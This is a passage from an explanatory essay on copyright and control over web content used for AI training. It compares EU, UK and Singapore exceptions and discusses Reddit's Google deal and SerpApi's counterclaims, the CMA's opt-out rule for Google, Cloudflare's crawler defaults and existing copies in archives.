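| EU, general exception | Probably, including for commercial use | Yes | Yes, if the rights holder reserves the use in a suitable form | Yes |
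| EU, research exception | Probably, for non-commercial research bodies and heritage institutions | Yes | No | Yes, with some duty to accommodate users of the exception |
| Singapore | Yes, including for commercial use | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Only for non-commercial research | Yes | No | Yes, but researchers can complain to the government |

A publisher gains most from the European system if it knows about the opt-out and uses it. It can keep its pages open to readers while refusing AI companies, and it doesn't have to prove that the crawler's operator agreed to a contract. In the invented negotiation over a newspaper's archive, a developer that thought it had at least an even chance of losing in court would pay up to $10 million for open pages with a valid opt-out. Without the opt-out, it could use the same pages without paying.

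Owners who do nothing get no such protection, and Lawenda's crawl showed that few ordinary European sites publish a refusal. Bersh, in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, argues that the opt-out breaks the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities. The EU can answer that an author who stays silent keeps the copyright and loses control over only one kind of use. That answer is legally fair, but it doesn't help a photographer who could have earned useful income from training licences.

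Publishers in Singapore cannot opt out of training through their terms. A publisher that objects has to use a login, a paywall or a bot check, which could make the web less open for readers as well as developers. Developers gain certainty because they don't have to interpret millions of notices or wait years for a court to weigh the four fair use factors, but they still have to pay for text behind a barrier.

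Requiring a licence for all commercial training, as Britain does, gives authors more bargaining power in theory, but it also favours developers that can afford to buy licences or train elsewhere. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by a group of copyright scholars, similarly warns that a rash decision in *Like Company* could leave Europe with a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, without ensuring that creators consent or get a share of the money.

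Academic researchers are better protected in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore than in the United States. Universities there can ignore a publisher's contractual ban on mining material they have lawfully obtained, while an American researcher may still have to obey the library's licence. The European research exception is less help to journalists and small companies, who must check whether publishers have reserved their rights, like any other commercial user. Congress could give American researchers the same protection from contract terms without deciding whether commercial training is fair use.

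## Who holds control: authors, platforms, search engines and holders of existing copies

Reddit's users own what they write, but Reddit decides which crawlers may collect it. A user can't stop Reddit from selling Google access to her posts, nor can she make Reddit share them with an AI company she would happily let train on them. Elsewhere, a search engine, a network company or someone who copied the page years ago may decide who gets access, and the author often has no say.

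### Reddit's licence and its deal with Google

Users give Reddit a licence to their posts when they join. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes this licence as worldwide, royalty-free, permanent and irrevocable. It is also non-exclusive, so users may license the same posts to anyone else. Reddit may sublicense the posts, passing its own permission on to a customer.

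If that licence is broad enough to cover AI training, Reddit can sell a developer both access to the posts and permission to train on them. The developer needs only access if courts decide that training is fair use, and needs both if they decide it isn't. The users get no money either way, because they licensed their posts to Reddit for free.

Google's deal with Reddit, which Public Knowledge puts at $60 million a year, works out at less than 60 cents a year for each of Reddit's 100 million or more daily users. A user is unlikely to earn more by licensing their posts alone, because developers want whole conversations, and a thread with fifty contributors has fifty copyright owners.

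On 28 August 2026, SerpApi filed counterclaims in Reddit's lawsuit over scraped search results, accusing Reddit of breaking antitrust law and ignoring its own users' wishes. No court has decided whether the accusations are true.

SerpApi alleges that since 1 July 2024 Reddit has sent Google a robots.txt file that allows crawling and sent everyone else a file that forbids it. It also alleges that the search engines Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant could not index new Reddit conversations from that day. Some of this has support from outside the lawsuit. Rijo reports that Microsoft publicly confirmed that Bing had stopped crawling Reddit, and that the consultancy Merj used a Google testing tool to see the file Google received, which still allowed indexing.

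Reddit had promised to keep giving access to the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages. SerpApi alleges that Reddit cut the Archive off in August 2025. SerpApi's founder discloses in *Reddit promised its users an open internet* that SerpApi has donated to the Archive.

The argument about users' wishes comes from Reddit's privacy policy, which tells users "you are directing us to share this information publicly and freely". SerpApi says Reddit broke this policy when it blocked the other search engines, according to MLex's *SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolizing users' content in US case* (2026). A court may well read the sentence as a warning that posts are public, since a privacy policy would be an unusual place to promise every crawler access to pages. SerpApi would also have to explain why it, rather than a user, may enforce the promise.

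The sentence could be more useful to SerpApi as a defence. Reddit's section 1201 claim depends on the copyright owners having authorised Google's bot check, SearchGuard. Users who told Reddit to share their posts freely may not have authorised a barrier around them. Judge Engelmayer has so far found it plausible that the copyright owners gave that authority.

SerpApi also points out that Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025, six months after Reddit shut out the other search engines. It treats the gap as evidence that Reddit was restricting access to make money rather than to protect anyone's copyright. That is quite possible, but a commercial motive is not unlawful in itself.

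The antitrust counts rest on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolising a market, and include a demand for triple damages. They face a serious obstacle because American companies may generally choose whom they deal with. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist seldom has a duty to help its rivals. SerpApi, which says it is building its own search engine, would have to define a market that Reddit dominates and show that the exclusion harmed competition in it. Reddit also signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, so Google is not its only customer. Engelmayer has paused the exchange of evidence on the antitrust counterclaim, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

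Reddit (2025) alleged in its complaint that SerpApi and two other scraping firms took almost three billion pages of Google results containing Reddit content in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also relies on a contract term that requires its partners to delete posts when users remove them, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). Somebody who has deleted a post about an illness may be glad that Reddit can enforce such a term, which she could not enforce herself. She may still resent Reddit's sale of everything else she wrote, but she cannot choose which of these powers Reddit has.

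### Search crawlers that also feed AI answers

A newspaper can own all the text on its site and still have little control over how a search engine uses it. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for the ordinary search results, for the AI Overviews that appear above them, and for AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search. A robots.txt setting called Google-Extended lets a site refuse to have its pages used in Google's AI products outside search, but it did not keep them out of AI answers within search. Heise's *EU opens proceedings against Google* reported at the end of 2025 that a site had to either admit all of Google's crawlers or block them all and disappear from the search results.

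Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for technology companies that it designates as having "strategic market status". It designated Google's search business in October 2025 and imposed a rule on Google's use of publishers' content on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let sites keep their pages out of AI answers and AI training. It may not lower a site's ordinary search ranking because the site opts out. Google must also take reasonable steps to credit its sources clearly, and tell each site how often its links appear in AI answers and how often people click them.

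Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let sites opt out page by page. A newspaper could then allow its film reviews to be used in AI answers but withhold its investigations.

The rule covers only what Google shows to people in the UK, but Google has offered an opt-out to sites everywhere since 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* notes that Google includes a site unless the owner opts out.

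Many publishers had asked the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better opt-out controls but would cost more. A separate AI crawler would let a site enforce its own refusal, because the site's server could block that crawler. With the opt-out, the site still sends Google the page and relies on Google not to use it in AI answers. The CMA replied that separate crawlers would need monitoring too, because Google could pass pages between its internal systems.

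Google objected to giving sites separate choices over training and retrieval for its products outside search. It said publishers could then free-ride by staying in AI answers for the traffic while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. The CMA saw no need to require separate choices. OpenAI already offers sites roughly this option, which suggests that it is workable for a developer.

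The International Center for Law and Economics warned the CMA that Google would need publishers' effective consent to use their pages in AI answers, while other AI developers would face only ordinary copyright law. That is true, but publishers depend on Google for readers in a way they do not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic.

The CMA calls the British rule independent of copyright policy, so a site can refuse Google whether or not the copying would infringe. An American newspaper can also use Google's worldwide opt-out, even if courts find such copying to be fair use, but no American law requires Google to keep offering it.

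### Whether sites can afford to opt out

In June, Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that opting out of its AI features would not affect a site's ranking in ordinary results. It also said that sites that opt out get no traffic from those features. AI Overviews alone had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by then.

Publishers have been slow to try Google's opt-out from its AI search features. They did not yet know how many readers the features sent them, and "Everyone is holding off", said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, also reports complaints that a site must opt out of all the features or none.

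Google began supplying the missing figures to sites worldwide on 1 December. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's claim that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from search overall. This figure does not show how many people would have visited a site if Google had not answered their question first.

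A better test is for a site to opt out and count the change in visits. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that did this and estimated that AI features had supplied 21 per cent of its clicks from Google. Clicks on its regular listings may have risen after it opted out, which would make the net loss smaller. One site is weak evidence about newspapers, but a loss of that size would matter to most of them.

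The European Commission has been investigating Google since December 2025 over its use of web pages and YouTube videos for AI. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and whether it gives itself privileged access that puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

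In July 2026 the European Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's AI search opt-out and what would influence their decision. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) says that their replies could determine the outcome, which might include a fine. Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026) argues that the opt-out gives publishers little control if they can't use it without losing traffic. By early December the Commission had not announced a decision.

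A separate EU order requires Google to give rival search engines and AI chatbots daily records of people's searches at prices based on cost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The order applies the Digital Markets Act, a law on very large platforms. These records can help a rival learn what people look for, but a newspaper may still block the rival's crawler.

Turkey has gone further than the EU on the terms publishers get. An interim order of 8 October 2026 requires Google to let news publishers refuse AI uses of their content without losing visibility in search. Google must also treat publishers alike and reflect the economic value of their content. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, notes that the announcement gave no deadline or technical method.

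### Network companies that set the default

Cloudflare can use its settings to control which crawlers reach the pages that pass through its network, though it owns none of those pages. Site owners can override its default block on training crawlers at any time, so much of Cloudflare's power comes from people rarely changing defaults. Crawler operators have less freedom, because they may need Cloudflare to recognize their crawlers before they can reach a very large number of sites.

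Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the rules, because it runs a market for licensing content. It told the CMA that Google's controls were more complex than separate crawlers would be. It and several other respondents, including the BBC, also said that finer controls would help licensing markets develop. Cloudflare's argument may be right, but regulators should not treat Cloudflare as a neutral party.

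Cloudflare has the least power over Googlebot, which it ultimately decided not to block. Sites can usually do without OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but not without appearing in Google's results. Cloudflare's default therefore gives competitors unequal access. It blocks GPTBot but lets Googlebot collect the same pages, and site owners have to trust Google's promise about how it uses them.

A default is also weak evidence of what an author wants. European law requires the rights holder to reserve the right to mine a work "expressly", and a developer could argue that a setting nobody chose does not count. A site owner could reply that it accepted the setting when it signed up for the service. A freelancer whose article appears on the site would have a harder time making that argument.

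### Copies that a block cannot reach

Suppose the newspaper with the bridge story blocks every AI crawler in April. By then Common Crawl may have the story in its March archive, the Internet Archive may display a copy, and a data seller and OpenAI may each have one too. The block doesn't affect these copies, because it only refuses new requests to the newspaper's server.

If Common Crawl removed the bridge story today, anyone who had already downloaded the relevant release would still have it. The robots.txt files saved with each release do not include refusals that sites added later, so a developer that wants to honour those has to check the sites again, as *Apertus* did.

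American law offers several ways to pursue a copy in someone else's hands, but each has a large gap.

| Legal tool | Who can use it | What it can reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claim | The copyright owner | Further copying, sale or public display; a court can order the destruction of infringing copies | Fails if the use is fair |
| Takedown notice | The copyright owner | Copies that users upload to a hosting service | Does not reach private storage |
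| Contract claim | A party to the contract | Copies held by the other party, if the terms limit their use or require deletion | Does not bind strangers |
| Section 1201 | Anyone injured by the circumvention | Getting past a barrier, or supplying a tool for it | Does not ban using the copy afterwards |
| Privacy law | Usually the person whom the data describes | Personal data, where a law gives a right to deletion | Exceptions, and no general federal right |

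Copyright gives the broadest control over existing copies because it applies no matter how someone got the copy. The newspaper could sue the data seller for selling its article even if the two have never dealt with each other. Reddit could not bring the same claim over its users' posts, and Judge Alsup's ruling against X suggests that Reddit's terms of service might not help either. A copyright owner normally has three years to sue, but each new infringing copy starts a new period, so copying an old crawl can lead to a new claim.

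Storing copies may also need its own justification, as it did for Anthropic's library of pirated books. A publisher could make a similar argument against a developer that keeps every scraped page indefinitely, though the argument would be weaker for pages that anyone could open for free.

Even a successful claim may leave the model alone, as the Anthropic settlement did.

The British rule on Google has the same limits. It does not require Google to remove a site's pages from models trained before the site opted out. Google may not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still take the site's pages from an open-source dataset. The Financial Times and the publishers of the Guardian and the Daily Mail objected that this would let Google bypass their opt-outs. The CMA answered that such datasets are available to anyone. That is a sensible reason not to single Google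 out, but it leaves publishers who opt out exposed to the use of copies others have already made.

Existing copies also affect competition between developers. A company founded today can download Common Crawl's old releases but not the private stores that OpenAI and Google have built up over years. As more sites block crawlers, those stores become harder to match. The CMA expected opt-outs to do little damage to the quality of Google's AI, partly because Google already has a large index and can pay for content. A small developer may have neither the index nor the money, so a publisher that refuses Common Crawl to resist the largest AI companies may hurt those companies less than their smaller competitors.

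The advantage is smaller for news, because even Google needs fresh pages to answer questions about today's events.

### Paying for content and keeping the web open

News publishers worry that they will be unable to fund reporting if AI companies can use it to answer readers' questions without paying. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? asked the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA shares some of the concern. It expects its rule to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and help them keep the traffic that funds their work, and it says it may take further measures if that is not enough.

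Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, worries about the toll booths that sites put up in response. He wrote in July 2026 that they are aimed mainly at AI companies, "But the rest of us get locked out along the way." His earlier Techdirt article, *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), criticised Reddit's suit against SerpApi. SerpApi makes much the same argument, though scraping is its business. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly worries that only the richest developers could afford compulsory payments.

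The publishers' argument is stronger for a newspaper than for a platform. A newspaper can spend licence fees on the reporters who produce its stories. Reddit pays for servers and staff, but it does not pay most of the people who write its posts, and they were writing them before Google offered a deal. A fee may help keep the forum running without being the reason people write the posts.

The argument against tolls depends on how a site charges. At one cent a page, the price in Cloudflare's example, a student who needs 10,000 articles for a thesis would owe $100, which a university could probably afford. Posted prices hurt small organisations mainly when they need as much text as a large AI company. An exclusive deal is worse for them because they can't buy access at any price. If SerpApi's allegations are right, Mojeek could not have got permission to crawl Reddit in July 2024 just by following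 the rules in Reddit's robots.txt file.

Free access for researchers and archives is a difficult compromise to maintain. Once an archive puts its copies online, an AI developer can take them from the archive instead of paying the original site, which gives the platform a reason to block the archive too. An archive could reduce the problem by letting anyone read individual pages but limiting bulk downloads to approved researchers, though somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

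Competition authorities could instead require a dominant platform to offer every search engine the same terms. That would answer the complaint that Reddit favoured Google, but it would not help Mojeek much if the price were $60 million a year. A small company would have a realistic chance of paying a charge based on the number of pages it fetched or on its revenue.
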